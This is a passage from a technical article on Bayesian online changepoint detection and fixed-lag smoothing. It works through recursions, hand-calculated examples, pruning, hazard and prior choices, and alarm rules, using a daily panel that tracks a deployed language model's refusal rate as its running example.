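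It is easy to mistake P(r_t = 0) for a useful changepoint probability. The documentation of Fast-BOCPD, an open-source package, describes it as the changepoint probability that the software returns. The documentation's mathematical description gives the original recursion, under which P(r_t = 0) would always equal the hazard. Its outline of the code instead scores the changepoint case with the prior, which would make P(r_t = 0) informative. Users of such a package can check for the problem by plotting P(r_t = 0) over time and seeing whether it stays flat at the hazard.

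### Letting the new observation open the regime

Byrd and colleagues use the other indexing, in which x_t is the first observation of the new regime when r_t = 0. This matches the convention in the panel example, where the run length is 0 on the Tuesday of the update. A run length of r now has r+1 observations behind it, and the formulas become

J_t(r+1) = J_{t−1}(r) × p_t(r+1) × (1 − H),

J_t(0) = p_t(0) × H × Σ_r J_{t−1}(r).

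The changepoint case now has its own prediction, p_t(0), which comes from the prior, while the prediction for each existing run comes from that run's data. An observation raises P(r_t = 0) when the predictions for the existing runs fit it badly. Fearnhead and Liu's recursion has the same structure.

The two indexings contain the same information. For any r, the posterior probability of run length r+1 in the original indexing equals (1−H) times the probability of run length r in Byrd and colleagues' version. An operator whose software uses the original indexing can get their probability for a run length of 0 by dividing the probability for a run length of 1 by 1−H. In *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022), the numbering differs again, and the run length resets to 1.

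The informative cell still rests on very little. Its odds are

H/(1−H) × p_t(0)/q_t,

where q_t is the average prediction of the existing runs, weighted by their probabilities. Past data influence only q_t. The evidence for a new regime consists of x_t alone, so one strange observation can raise the cell as much as the first observation after a genuine change.

### Four observations by hand

Suppose an operator sends one prompt a day and records 0 for an answer and 1 for a refusal. The first four results are 0, 0, 0, 1. The prior for the refusal rate is uniform. The hazard is 0.1, which is far higher than a real operator would choose but keeps the small probabilities visible. The calculation uses Byrd and colleagues' indexing.

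We assume the first observation starts a regime, so r_1 = 0 with probability 1. Each product in the table below is the previous probability of the run, times its predictive probability for the new observation, times 0.9 if the run continues or 0.1 if a new one begins. Dividing each product by the sum of the products at that step gives the posterior.

| Step and observation | Run length | Calculation | Product | Posterior |
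|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 0 | 1 | 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 | 0.6000 | 0.923 |
| | 0 | 1 × 1/2 × 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.077 |
| Step 3: 0 | 2 | 0.923 × 3/4 × 0.9 | 0.6231 | 0.866 |
| | 1 | 0.077 × 2/3 × 0.9 | 0.0462 | 0.064 |
| | 0 | 1 × 1/2 × 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.070 |
| Step 4: 1 | 3 | 0.866 × 1/5 × 0.9 | 0.1559 | 0.646 |
| | 2 | 0.064 × 1/4 × 0.9 | 0.0144 | 0.060 |
| | 1 | 0.070 × 1/3 × 0.9 | 0.0209 | 0.086 |
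| | 0 | 1 × 1/2 × 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.207 |

The products add up to 0.65 at step 2, 0.7192 at step 3 and 0.2412 at step 4. The rows for a run length of 0 start from 1 because a new regime can follow any of the old runs, whose probabilities add up to 1.

At step 4, a refusal had probability 1/5 under the unbroken run and 1/2 under a new regime with a uniform prior. Observing one therefore raised P(r_t = 0), the probability of a new regime, from 0.070 to 0.207. An unbroken run is still three times as likely, though a fifth observation could change that.

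In the original indexing, the same four observations give probabilities of 0.582, 0.054, 0.078, 0.187 and 0.100 for run lengths of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first four probabilities are the final column of the table multiplied by 0.9, and the last is the hazard, as at every earlier step.

### Cost and pruning

Each observation adds a possible run length, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of observations so far. After a year, a daily panel has 365 hypotheses with two sufficient statistics each, and an hourly panel has 8,760. An ordinary computer can easily handle either number, so the operator can keep every hypothesis.

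Faster streams require pruning the run-length hypotheses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, worked with firewall logs arriving at more than 30,000 events a second. They keep a fixed number of hypotheses and discard the least probable one whenever they add a new one. Keeping ten gave stable results in their tests. Adams and MacKay suggest cutting off the tail of the run-length distribution when the tail's total probability falls below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. The average computation per step then depends on the typical run length instead of the age of the stream, although the worst case still grows. Byrd and colleagues set any single run-length probability below about 10⁻⁵ to zero.

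Fearnhead and Liu reduce N hypotheses to M by a partly random method. They find the number α for which Σ min(1, w_i/α) = M, where w_i is the probability of hypothesis i. They keep every hypothesis whose probability is at least α and leave its weight unchanged. They keep each of the others with probability w_i/α and, if it is kept, set its weight to α. On average, each hypothesis keeps its original weight, so an improbable one may still be kept and become more probable as later data arrive. Fearnhead and Liu also prove that one such reduction changes the cumulative distribution of changepoint times by at most α.

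The loss of accuracy from pruning is usually small. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) describes the error from Fearnhead and Liu's resampling as negligible. *Generalized Event Cameras* (2024) reports that pruning did not substantially affect detection in a test on simulated yes-or-no data.

The cutoff for deleting hypotheses should be far below the hazard, because a new regime starts with a probability close to the hazard. Rare changes therefore need a lower cutoff. Suppose an hourly panel of 100 prompts uses a hazard of 1 in 10,000, a uniform prior for the new refusal rate and a known old rate of 4%. If the first hour of a possible new regime has 4 refusals, that count is about 20 times more probable under the old rate than under the uniform prior. The new hypothesis then starts with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a cutoff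 of 10⁻⁵ would delete it immediately. Another hypothesis starts an hour later, so the deletion usually causes only a short delay in detection or a slightly wrong date for the change.

### What an alarm can read

The posterior gives a probability for each possible run length, and the operator has to turn these into a decision. According to Byrd and colleagues, practitioners commonly take the most probable run length and look for a sudden drop. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) also bases its inference on the most probable run length.

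A longer version of the hand-worked example shows how one observation can make this number jump. It uses the same uniform prior and hazard of 0.1, but has eleven answers before the refusal and one after it.

| Latest observation | Most probable run length | Probability of a run length of 2 or less | Probability of a run length of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th: answer | 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 12th: refusal | 0 | 51% | 33% |
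| 13th: answer | 12 | 34% | 8% |

After the refusal, a new regime has a probability of 33% and the unbroken run has 30%. The most probable run length therefore falls to 0, although the odds are two to one against a regime having begun with that observation. After one more answer, it rises back to 12. The probabilities did change substantially, but a lead of three percentage points was enough to cause the largest possible drop in the most probable run length. The blog post *Non-stationary coin tosses* (2024) warns that the most probable run length can be noisy even when the model's assumptions are all correct.

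The probability of a short run is the sum of several cells, so it does not depend on which of them is slightly larger. It also rose sharply on the single refusal, so an alarm threshold of 50% would have been a poor choice. But the operator can raise that threshold to 90%, whereas the most probable run length has no threshold to adjust. The threshold has to account for the hazard, because the hazard alone implies a 27% chance of a changepoint in the last three steps here. The operator should also ignore the first few steps after starting the monitor, when every possible run is short.

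A single cell has the opposite weakness to the maximum, because a change can be clear from the whole posterior but not from that cell. Consider again the panel of 100 prompts, with known rates of 4% and 10%, a daily hazard of 1/100 and a normal regime on Monday. Suppose the update arrives on Tuesday but the refusal counts for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 7, 10 and 10. Seven refusals are weak evidence of a change, so P(r_t = 0) is only 1.5% on Tuesday. It is 17% on Wednesday and 1% on Thursday, so an alarm that requires 50% in this cell does not go off on any of the three days. Over the same days, the probability of a run length of 2 or less rises from 1.5% to 42% and then to 96%. By Thursday the posterior makes it almost certain that a change has happened, but not when it started, with a probability of 57% for Tuesday and 37% for Wednesday.

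For a refusal monitor, the sum is the better default because detecting a change in the model is more urgent than finding the day it happened. The operator can use the individual cells afterwards to date the change.

Software packages use different rules for reporting a changepoint. Fast-BOCPD's *API Reference* lists settings for P(r_t = 0), for a reset of the most probable run length to a low value, and for a sharp drop from a previously long run. Facebook's Kats library waits for a set number of further observations, ten by default, before it reports a changepoint. According to its documentation, a short wait may lead it to report a spike as a change. In Salesforce's Merlion library, "lag" means the maximum delay allowed for detection, and a higher value can detect more of the real changes but also produce more false alarms. An operator who copied a lag between Kats and Merlion could get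 the opposite of the intended effect.

Some methods use the comparison between runs as the alarm. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) uses a restarted version of the algorithm, which raises an alarm when any later starting point outweighs the original one. The paper cites a proof that this version's detection delay is asymptotically optimal. In the *Generalized Event Cameras* test, restarting also reduced the delay. The restarted version calculates the weights differently from the ordinary posterior. With the ordinary weights, the same comparison would have raised an alarm at the lone refusal after eleven answers.

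### Setting the hazard

A higher hazard makes the monitor more sensitive, as Tuesday's 10 refusals showed. But if the hazard is too high, the posterior keeps moving probability to short runs, whose predictions are vague because they are based on little data.

Mellor and Shapiro learn the hazard from the stream with a counting method from Wilson and colleagues. If *a* changes have happened in *t* steps, the estimated hazard is (*a*+1)/(*t*+2). Since *a* is unknown, the algorithm keeps a joint distribution over the run length and *a*. The number of hypotheses then grows with the square of *t*, so Mellor and Shapiro limit it with Fearnhead and Liu's resampling. They also considered adjusting the hazard by gradient descent, but adjusting it at every step did not appear to work well in their initial trials.

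One endpoint changes too seldom for this formula to help much. It starts with a hazard of 1/2, which would make the monitor extremely prone to false alarms in its first days. If no change occurs, it gives 1/102 after 100 days and 1/367 after a year, so for a long time the estimate mostly reflects how long the operator has been watching. Records from many endpoints, such as those from the hourly watch that gave about one change in 420 days, are a better starting point.

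Kats instead tries several settings and keeps those under which the model best predicts the data. Its default candidates for the hazard run from 0.001 to 0.02 per observation. The lowest is ten times the estimated hourly rate for commercial endpoints, so someone sampling hourly would need to add lower values.

### Setting the prior for a new regime

The prior for the new regime's parameters often matters more than the hazard, though operators are less likely to think about it. It determines p_t(0), the new regime's prediction, which is compared with the predictions of the existing runs. A prior spread over every possible refusal rate assigns little probability to any particular count, which initially lowers the posterior probability of a new regime even when it is real.

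The next table shows how large this effect is for the panel. The old rate is known to be 4%, the hazard is 1/100, at most one change happens, and there are 10 refusals every day from Tuesday onward. Each entry is the probability that the new regime began on Tuesday.

| Prior for the new refusal rate | After Tuesday | After Wednesday | After Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 22% | 87% | 96% |
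| Beta(1,9), with a mean of 10% | 7% | 61% | 94% |
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 2% | 30% | 88% |

The uniform prior requires about one more day of data than knowing the new rate would. Almost all of this disadvantage comes from Tuesday. After one panel, the new run's estimate of the rate is already close to 10%, and it predicts Wednesday's count nearly as well as if the rate were known. For a model that rarely refuses, a prior like Beta(1,9) is a reasonable compromise because it favours low rates without ruling out a jump to 40%.

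A badly scaled prior can also make the method find far too many changes. Wang and colleagues first ran their detector on network traffic with the same default prior for every series, including a mean of zero. When they instead set the prior's mean and noise level from the first few observations, the number of detected changepoints fell from 15 to 3 in the hourly series and from 1,280 to 86 in the per-minute series, but only from 57,737 to 37,112 in the per-second series. These series have no independent record of true changes, so the lower counts do not prove that the tuned detector was more accurate. But the default prior's 1,280 changes in 21,600 minutes average one every 17 minutes, too many for an operator to investigate. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) likewise finds that inappropriate parameters worsen the predictions and blur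 the run-length distribution.

In their mining example, Byrd and colleagues give the yearly accident rate a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a rate of 10⁻⁴, which has a mean of 10,000 accidents a year. The actual rate was about 3 a year before the safety law of 1887 and about 1 afterwards. Under that prior, any small count has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the filter should have been very slow to start a new regime, but they report that its most probable run length was very unstable. Perhaps the printed settings differ from those in their code. Until someone reruns the example with a sensible prior, it is hard to tell how much of the instability that the lag removed came from the filter and how much from its settings.

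An operator can avoid most of these problems by calibrating the prior before monitoring begins. The operator can run the panel on earlier versions of the model, or on other models from the same provider, and choose a prior wide enough to cover their refusal rates. The trial weeks used to measure the panel's noise are not enough for this, because they do not show what the refusal rate might be after an update.

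## Revising the estimate after a fixed lag

In the example worked by hand, the stream 0, 0, 0, 1 ended with a probability of 0.207 that the lone refusal started a new regime. When a fifth result arrives, the filter estimates the run length at step 5 but does not revise its estimate for step 4. Byrd and colleagues' algorithm, LEXO ("lagged exact online"), also updates the earlier estimate. It runs the ordinary filter forward, then works back ℓ steps from the newest posterior.

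### The backward recursion

Let x_{1:t} stand for all the data up to step t, and let s = t − ℓ be the step under review. The aim is to find P(r_s = r | x_{1:t}), the probability that the run length at step s was r given everything observed since. At step s+1, either the regime continued and the run length became r+1, or a new regime began and it became 0. Therefore

P(r_s = r | x_{1:t}) = P(r_s = r, r_{s+1} = r+1 | x_{1:t}) + P(r_s = r, r_{s+1} = 0 | x_{1:t}).

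The term for a continuing regime is P(r_{s+1} = r+1 | x_{1:t}), because a run length of r+1 can only follow a run length of r.

The term for a new regime is the product of P(r_{s+1} = 0 | x_{1:t}) and P(r_s = r | r_{s+1} = 0, x_{1:t}). If a new regime began at step s+1, the data from then on depend on new parameters, so they contain no information about how long the old regime had lasted. The second factor therefore depends only on the data up to step s. If the hazard is the same for every run length, the fact that a change came next is equally uninformative about the old run, and the factor reduces to the filtered probability P(r_s = r | x_{1:s}). The result is the recursion of Byrd and colleagues:

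P(r_{t−ℓ} = r | x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t−ℓ+1} = r+1 | x_{1:t}) + P(r_{t−ℓ} = r | x_{1:t−ℓ}) × P(r_{t−ℓ+1} = 0 | x_{1:t}).

With ℓ = 1, every term on the right comes from the two latest filtered posteriors. With ℓ = 2, the terms conditioned on x_{1:t} come from the calculation for ℓ = 1, and so on. To reach a lag of 30, the algorithm has to compute the estimate for every shorter lag first, so the operator gets all 30 revised estimates with no more computation than the lag-30 estimate requires.

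Revising the estimate takes little computation. Each backward step requires one multiplication and one addition for each of at most t possible run lengths, so each new observation takes O(ℓt) operations. For a daily panel that has run for a year, a three-day lag takes about 1,100 multiplications per observation. The backward pass doesn't reuse the raw data, but the program must keep the last ℓ filtered posteriors in memory.

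Other methods smooth by running a second filter backwards in time. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes one that multiplies the forward and backward filters and divides by the prior. For n observations, the exact calculation takes time proportional to n³, but an approximation takes time proportional to n. Smoothing this way suits a completed record better than a live stream, where the backward filter would have to restart every day.

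### When the hazard depends on the run length

Byrd and colleagues assume a constant hazard in their proof, but the result also holds when the hazard varies by date. If an operator knows that a provider will release an update on Thursday, they can raise Thursday's hazard. The increase applies equally to every run length, so it cancels out of the backward step.

The recursion fails if the hazard depends on how long the current regime has lasted, as it would for a provider that updates its models about once a month. Suppose two run lengths are equally probable at step s, with a 2% chance of a change next for the shorter run and a 10% chance for the longer. If a change does come next, the longer run is five times as probable as the shorter, or 83% against 17%. The recursion as printed would leave them at 50% each. The correct version replaces the filtered probability in the last term by

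P(r_s = r | x_{1:s}) × h(r) / Σ_j P(r_s = j | x_{1:s}) × h(j),

where h(r) is the probability that a run of length r ends at the next step. Adams and MacKay allow hazards of this kind in the forward pass, so someone who adds the backward pass to existing software should check which kind it uses.

Fearnhead and Liu described a backward pass ten years earlier, but theirs samples histories instead of calculating probabilities. It draws the time of the latest changepoint from the newest filtered distribution, moves back to that time, draws the previous changepoint from the distribution stored there, and continues to the start of the data. Their forward pass allows any distribution of regime lengths, but the backward draws, as printed, use the stored distributions without the weights h(r), so they too are exact only when the hazard does not depend on run length.

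### A fifth and a sixth result

For the stream 0, 0, 0, 1, the backward step needs the filtered posterior at step 5. If the fifth result is a refusal, the probability of a run length of 1 is 0.290 and that of a run length of 0 is 0.117. The revised probability that a regime began at step 4 is then

0.290 + 0.207 × 0.117 = 0.314.

If the fifth result is an answer, the corresponding figures are 0.109 and 0.088, and the revised probability is 0.109 + 0.207 × 0.088 = 0.127. The same calculation revises the rest of the distribution.

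| Run length at step 4 | Filtered, after 4 results | After a fifth result of 1 | After a fifth result of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no change yet) | 0.646 | 0.528 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 0 (new regime) | 0.207 | 0.314 | 0.127 |

Before the fifth result arrives, the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.429 and an answer 0.571. The average of the two possible revisions is

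0.429 × 0.314 + 0.571 × 0.127 = 0.207,

which is the filtered estimate again. This holds for any event E and any next observation x. By the definition of conditional probability, P(x | past) × P(E | past, x) = P(E, x | past), and summing the right-hand side over all possible values of x gives P(E | past).

If the changepoint model is right, a lag raises some estimates and lowers others but leaves their average unchanged. It helps the operator somewhat in telling real changes from false ones. In this example, the lag-1 estimate averages 0.249 when a regime did begin at step 4 and 0.196 when it did not. The gap is narrow because one yes-or-no result provides little evidence. A panel of 100 prompts separates the cases much faster, as when Wednesday's count moved Tuesday's 22% to either 87% or 2%.

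A sixth result spreads the estimates further apart.

| Results 5 and 6 | Probability under the model | Revised probability of a change at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.402 |
| 1, 0 | 0.19 | 0.201 |
| 0, 1 | 0.19 | 0.178 |
| 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.101 |

The weighted average is still 0.207, but the revised estimate has about a one in four chance of crossing an alarm threshold of 0.3, which the filtered estimate did not reach. It also has a better than even chance of falling below a threshold of 0.2, which the filtered estimate did cross. The lag can therefore add or remove alarms depending on the threshold, so an operator who introduces a lag has to choose the threshold again.

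### The same number in the current posterior

The revised estimate is less of a discovery than it appears, because most of it is already in the filter's latest output. Suppose a change happened at step t−ℓ. Either no further change has happened since, in which case the current run length is exactly ℓ, or at least one has. These cases cannot overlap, and a current run length of ℓ always implies a change at t−ℓ. Therefore

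P(r_{t−ℓ} = 0 | x_{1:t}) = P(r_t = ℓ | x_{1:t}) + P(a change at t−ℓ and another since | x_{1:t}).

In the example, the revised probability of 0.314 is the sum of 0.290, the filter's probability at step 5 for a run length of 1, and 0.024, the probability that regimes began at both step 4 and step 5.

The extra term is at most the probability that some change has happened in the last ℓ steps, P(r_t < ℓ | x_{1:t}). An operator can read this limit from the current posterior without running the backward pass. For a real endpoint the term will usually be tiny, because at the estimated hazard of 1 in 420 per day, the chance of a second change within three days of the first is about 0.7%. The term looks substantial in the example only because the hazard there is 0.1.

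If the operator rules out a second change, the revised probability of a change equals the filtered probability that the run length matches the lag. In the earlier week with 7, 10 and 10 refusals, a two-day lag would raise the probability of a change on Tuesday from 1.5% to 57%, which is also the probability of a run length of 2 in Thursday's filtered posterior.

The backward pass adds information when one change soon follows another, because the current run length then reaches back only to the later change. With a deployed model, this can happen when the provider withdraws an update within the lag. The pass also improves estimates of past parameters. In the example, the filter estimates the refusal rate at step 4 as 0.42, and a fifth result revises that estimate to 0.54 or 0.33, depending on the result. Neither benefit lets the operator learn of a change any sooner.

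### Simulated streams with known changes

Byrd and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 streams of each kind and five equally spaced changepoints in every stream. The first kind was normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rose by 1 at each changepoint. The second was normal data with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that quadrupled at each changepoint. The third was Poisson counts with a mean that began at 1 and rose by 4 at each changepoint. Byrd and colleagues used vague priors and a hazard of 1/50, and compared the filter with lags from 1 to 30.

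The run-length plot shows the median, over the 1,000 streams, of each stream's most probable run length at each time. The filter's median kept rising for a while after each true changepoint before it dropped. Adding a lag moved the drop closer to the true changepoint, and longer lags moved it closer still.

That is good evidence that the lagged method dates changes more accurately, but weak evidence about its stability, which is why Byrd and colleagues recommend it. If the most probable run length collapses for a day in 5% of streams, at a different time in each, the median across streams will not move. An operator watching a single stream would see every collapse in it. The plots also show each lagged estimate at the time it describes, although it only becomes available ℓ steps later, so a drop that looks earlier on the plot may have come later in practice.

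For the parameters, the ratio is the filter's error divided by the lagged method's error, so a ratio above 1 means the lagged method has the smaller error. The error is the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true parameter, plus the posterior variance. The table gives the ratio at three moments around a changepoint at step 200.

| Data | Step | Lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Lag 15 | Lag 30 |
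|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting mean | 197 | 2.03 | 4.08 | 3.68 | 2.67 | 0.62 |
| | 200 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| | 220 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Shifting spread | 197 | 5.08 | 37.4 | 7.35 | 4.96 | 3.40 |
| | 200 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 8.22 | 4.97 |
| | 220 | 37.1 | 10,760 | 14,027 | 13,469 | 14,063 |
| Poisson counts | 197 | 1.34 | 1.62 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| | 200 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
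| | 220 | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1.98 | 2.33 | 3.53 |

Most of the ratios favour the lag, but the comparison is uneven because the lagged method uses more data. To estimate the parameter at step 220, the filter uses the data up to step 220, while the lag-30 method uses the data up to step 250. Extra data reduce the posterior variance, which is part of the error measure, so we should expect some improvement. The ratios in the thousands probably reflect the filter's poor estimates under a vague prior more than the effect of the lag. Byrd and colleagues note that the filter's estimates for the shifting spread were too poor to fit on their plot.

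The ratios below 1 are more informative. At step 197, three steps before the change, a lag of 10 makes the error for Poisson counts almost three times as large. Byrd and colleagues attribute this to the many observations from the next regime that a long lag includes. The filter is at its most accurate then, because it has a long run of data from the old regime and no evidence of a change. The lagged method has evidence that a change happened at about this time, but not exactly when. If it assigns some probability to a change at step 196 or 197, it mixes the new regime's rate into its estimate of the old one.

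This is consistent with the rule that more data help, because that rule applies to the average over streams generated by the model itself. The streams here had changes at fixed times and always in the same direction, and the table shows only a few moments.

Byrd and colleagues recommend using the longest possible lag to detect changepoints and a shorter one to estimate parameters. This makes sense for reconstructing the history of a stream, but the longer the lag, the later a live monitor reports a change. Their experiments don't show how much this delay matters, because they recorded neither alarm times nor false alarms. They could have calculated the delays from their simulation, where the true changepoints were known. Measuring false alarms would have required only an additional set of streams without changes.

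### Stock returns and mining accidents

The Dow Jones example shows how large the omitted delay can be. Byrd and colleagues modelled daily returns from July 1972 to June 1975 with a mean of zero and a changing variance. They set the hazard at 1/250, used lags of up to 100 trading days, and matched the changes to political and economic events. The last column below adds 100 days to the lagged method's date, because the lag-100 estimate for any day is not available until 100 days later.

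| Matched event | Day of event | Filter's run length drops | Lag-100 date for the change | Lag-100 estimate first exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US role in the Vietnam War ends | 142 | 208 | 178 | 278 |
| Oil embargo begins | 327 | 346 | 330 | 430 |
| Nixon refuses to hand over tapes | 379 | 424 | 384 | 484 |
| Test-ban treaty signed | 504 | none | 505 | 605 |
| Nixon's role in Watergate revealed | 526 | 544 | 526 | 626 |
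| Democrats take control in Congress | 591 | none | 591 | 691 |
| Antitrust suit against AT&T | 602 | 657 | 601 | 701 |

The oil embargo began on day 327. The lagged method's date for it, day 330, is much closer than the filter's, day 346, but the lag-100 estimate was not available before day 430. Day 346 is when the filter's most probable run length dropped, and an investor watching it could have reacted that day. For the five changes that both methods found, the filter's signal came between 44 and 84 trading days before the lag-100 estimate was available.

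The filter may also have dated the changes better than the table implies. Its most probable run length can drop to a value above zero, which dates the change to that many days earlier. For example, a drop to 12 on day 346 would date the change to day 334. Byrd and colleagues do not report these values, so readers cannot tell from the table which method dated the changes more accurately.

With lags of 50 and 100, the method found two changes, near days 505 and 591, that are not in the filter's list. Each was soon followed by another change, one after 21 days and the other after 10. This is the situation in which the backward pass contains information that the current posterior lacks, so the result fits the theory well. It is less clear whether the two changes were real. The filter could also have responded to one of them, because Byrd and colleagues left some jumps out of its list.

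The events are not conclusive evidence for the estimated dates, because in an eventful period some event falls near almost any date. Adams and MacKay marked three events on the same series. Both papers include the oil embargo, but Byrd and colleagues mark the end of American involvement in Vietnam where Adams and MacKay mark the conviction of two Watergate defendants three days later. The lagged method also dates the last change to the day before the lawsuit that supposedly caused it.

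On the yearly counts of mining accidents, lags of 25 and 30 years both gave a change at year 41. Byrd and colleagues link it to the safety law of 1887, although year 41 is 1891 if 1851 is year 1. A new law may well take four years to reduce accidents. With a lag of 25 years, the estimate for 1891 would not have been available until 1916. The extreme prior is another reason for caution about this example. Adams and MacKay used a much less extreme one when they analysed the same accidents by week.

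### Why more lag soon stops helping

Each further day of lag improves the estimate less than the day before, which makes a long lag harder to justify. The next table shows why, using the panel of 100 prompts. It extends the earlier case in which both refusal rates are known and there are 10 refusals every day from Tuesday.

| Estimate made on | Lag | Probability that the change came on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
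| Tuesday | 0 days | 22.4% |
| Wednesday | 1 day | 86.6% |
| Thursday | 2 days | 96.2% |
| Friday | 3 days | 96.5% |
| Saturday | 4 days | 96.5% |

The remaining 3.5% will never disappear. Almost all of it is the probability that Tuesday was an unlucky day in the old regime and the change came on Wednesday. Whether the change came on Tuesday or Wednesday, the model was in its new regime by Thursday, so the counts from Thursday onward are equally probable either way and can't be used to distinguish the two dates. If the new rate is unknown, later counts do help a little, because they improve the estimate of that rate.

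The same limit applies to analyses of completed series. *Change point detection and inference in multivariable nonparametric models under mixing conditions* (2023) proves that, for a jump of fixed size, the error in dating a changepoint stays bounded however long the series becomes.

The theory of hidden Markov models explains how quickly an estimate approaches its limit. In these models, an unseen state changes at random among possible values, and each observation depends only on the current state. A panel that switches between two known refusal rates is a simple example. The averaging property from the hand-worked example makes a sequence of revised probabilities a martingale, a fact Lember (2009) uses in *On approximation of smoothing probabilities for hidden Markov models*. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge, so the revisions shrink toward zero.

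Successive revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final estimate is the sum of their expected squares. An estimate that starts at p and ends between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most p(1−p), which is 0.164 for the starting value of 0.207. Because the sum over infinitely many revisions cannot exceed this bound, the typical size of a revision (its root mean square) must approach zero. In the hand-worked example, it is 0.093 for the fifth result and 0.071 for the sixth.

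Lember also proves that the decline is exponential. Data more than ℓ steps after a given moment can change that moment's smoothed probabilities by at most C × ρ^ℓ, where ρ is a constant below 1 and C varies with the data. The theorem covers models with a finite number of states, so it applies to the panel with known rates but not directly to the version in which a new regime can have any rate.

An operator would like to know the value of ρ. Shue, Anderson and Dey show in *Exponential Stability of Filters and Smoothers for Hidden Markov Models* that the benefit of extra lag fades at the same rate as the influence of the filter's starting point. They borrow a rule of thumb from the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a continuously varying quantity, where a lag of four or five time constants gives almost all the benefit. In their simulations of a two-state model, smoothing helped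 most when the state rarely switched. With a 5% chance of a switch at each step, the filter's error variance was 0.064, and smoothing reduced it to below 0.046. When the state switched almost at random, smoothing made hardly any difference.

Their simplest estimate of the useful lag depends only on how often the state switches, and gives 38 steps for the 5% case. For a two-state panel with a daily hazard of 1 in 420, the same formula gives about 840 days, which is far too long when the panel's observations can be used to date a change to within a day or two. The formula gives an upper limit because it ignores the information in the observations. It was close to the true useful lag in their simulations because the switches were frequent, but it is useless when changes are rare and each observation is informative.

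Peres and Quas (2010), in *Entropy Rate for Hidden Markov Chains with rare transitions*, study exactly that case. They compare the likelihood of the true changepoint with that of a date δ steps away. Only the observations between the two dates matter, and the probability that they favour the wrong date is at most C × η^δ, where η is below 1 and does not depend on how rare changes are. For the panel, one can calculate such a bound from the overlap between the two binomial distributions:

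η = (√(0.04 × 0.10) + √(0.96 × 0.90))^100 ≈ 0.48, with C = 1.

The chance that the counts fit a particular wrong date at least as well as the right one is therefore at most 48% for a date one day away, 11% for three days and 3% for five. With one prompt a day instead of 100, this bound would take about 95 days to halve. The right lag depends mainly on how informative each day's count is, so an operator who doubles the panel can roughly halve the lag.

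Much of the published advice on choosing a lag comes from methods that approximate the posterior, and not all of it applies to LEXO. *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) and *Particle-based adaptive-lag online marginal smoothing in general state-space models* (2018) both describe a trade-off for particle methods, which represent the posterior by a set of simulated histories. If the lag is too short, the estimate is biased, because later data would still have changed it. If it is too long, few distinct histories survive and the estimate becomes erratic. The 2018 paper cites a proposal to let the lag grow with the logarithm of the length of the stream. LEXO adds up exact probabilities, so a long lag does not make its estimate erratic, but it does require more computation, more storage and a longer wait. *An Adaptive Online Smoother with Closed-Form Solutions and Information-Theoretic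 Lag Selection* (2024) describes a smoother that adjusts the lag to how far back each new observation still matters, which could suit a metric that is noisier in some weeks than in others.

One theoretical result seems to favour smoothing strongly when changes are rare, with a relative advantage over filtering that grows as they become rarer. If changes occur with a small probability p per step, a filter's error rate in estimating the current state is at least a constant times p × |log p|, according to a bound that Peres and Quas cite from Khasminskii and Zeitouni. Smoothing reduces the error rate to order p, as *Asymptotic smoothing errors for hidden Markov models* (Shue, Anderson and De Bruyne, 2000) also found.

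The factor |log p| comes from the time a filter takes to overcome the prior odds against a change. With a daily hazard of 1 in 420, the log of those odds is about 6.0. Each day of data after the update adds an average of about 3.4 to the log odds in favor of a change, so the filter typically misclassifies the first day or two of the new regime. A smoother later corrects the estimates for those days, but it needs the same two days of counts.

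## What a lag gains and costs as an alarm rule

The backward pass improves the estimate for a past day, but each day the operator must decide whether to raise an alarm now or wait for another count. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a simple version of this problem in the early 1960s, and his solution contains no lag.

### Shiryaev's rule

In Shiryaev's problem, a change happens only once, and its date follows a geometric prior, so the hazard is the same every day. The observations are independent, and the operator knows their distributions before and after the change. Each day of undetected change costs the same amount. If T is the day of the alarm and ν the day of the change, the aim is to minimise

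P(T < ν) + λ × E[(T − ν)⁺],

in the notation of Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay, with early alarms counted as zero, multiplied by the cost λ of one day's delay relative to one false alarm.

Let p_t be the probability that the change has happened, given all the data up to day t. Shiryaev proved that the best possible rule raises the alarm on the first day that p_t reaches a fixed threshold. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) gives the result in a slightly more general form that allows for a change before monitoring began.

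Veeravalli and Banerjee outline the proof. Suppose a false alarm is as bad as F days of delay. Raising an alarm today has an expected loss of F × (1 − p_t). Waiting has an expected loss of p_t for the day, plus the expected loss from acting as well as possible from tomorrow. Both losses depend on the data only through p_t, because p_t and tomorrow's count are enough to calculate tomorrow's probability. The loss from an alarm is a straight line in p_t that falls to zero at p_t = 1. The loss from waiting is a concave curve that lies above the line at p_t = 1, where waiting adds a full day of delay. The curve can therefore cross the line only once, so waiting is better below some value of p_t and an alarm is better above it.

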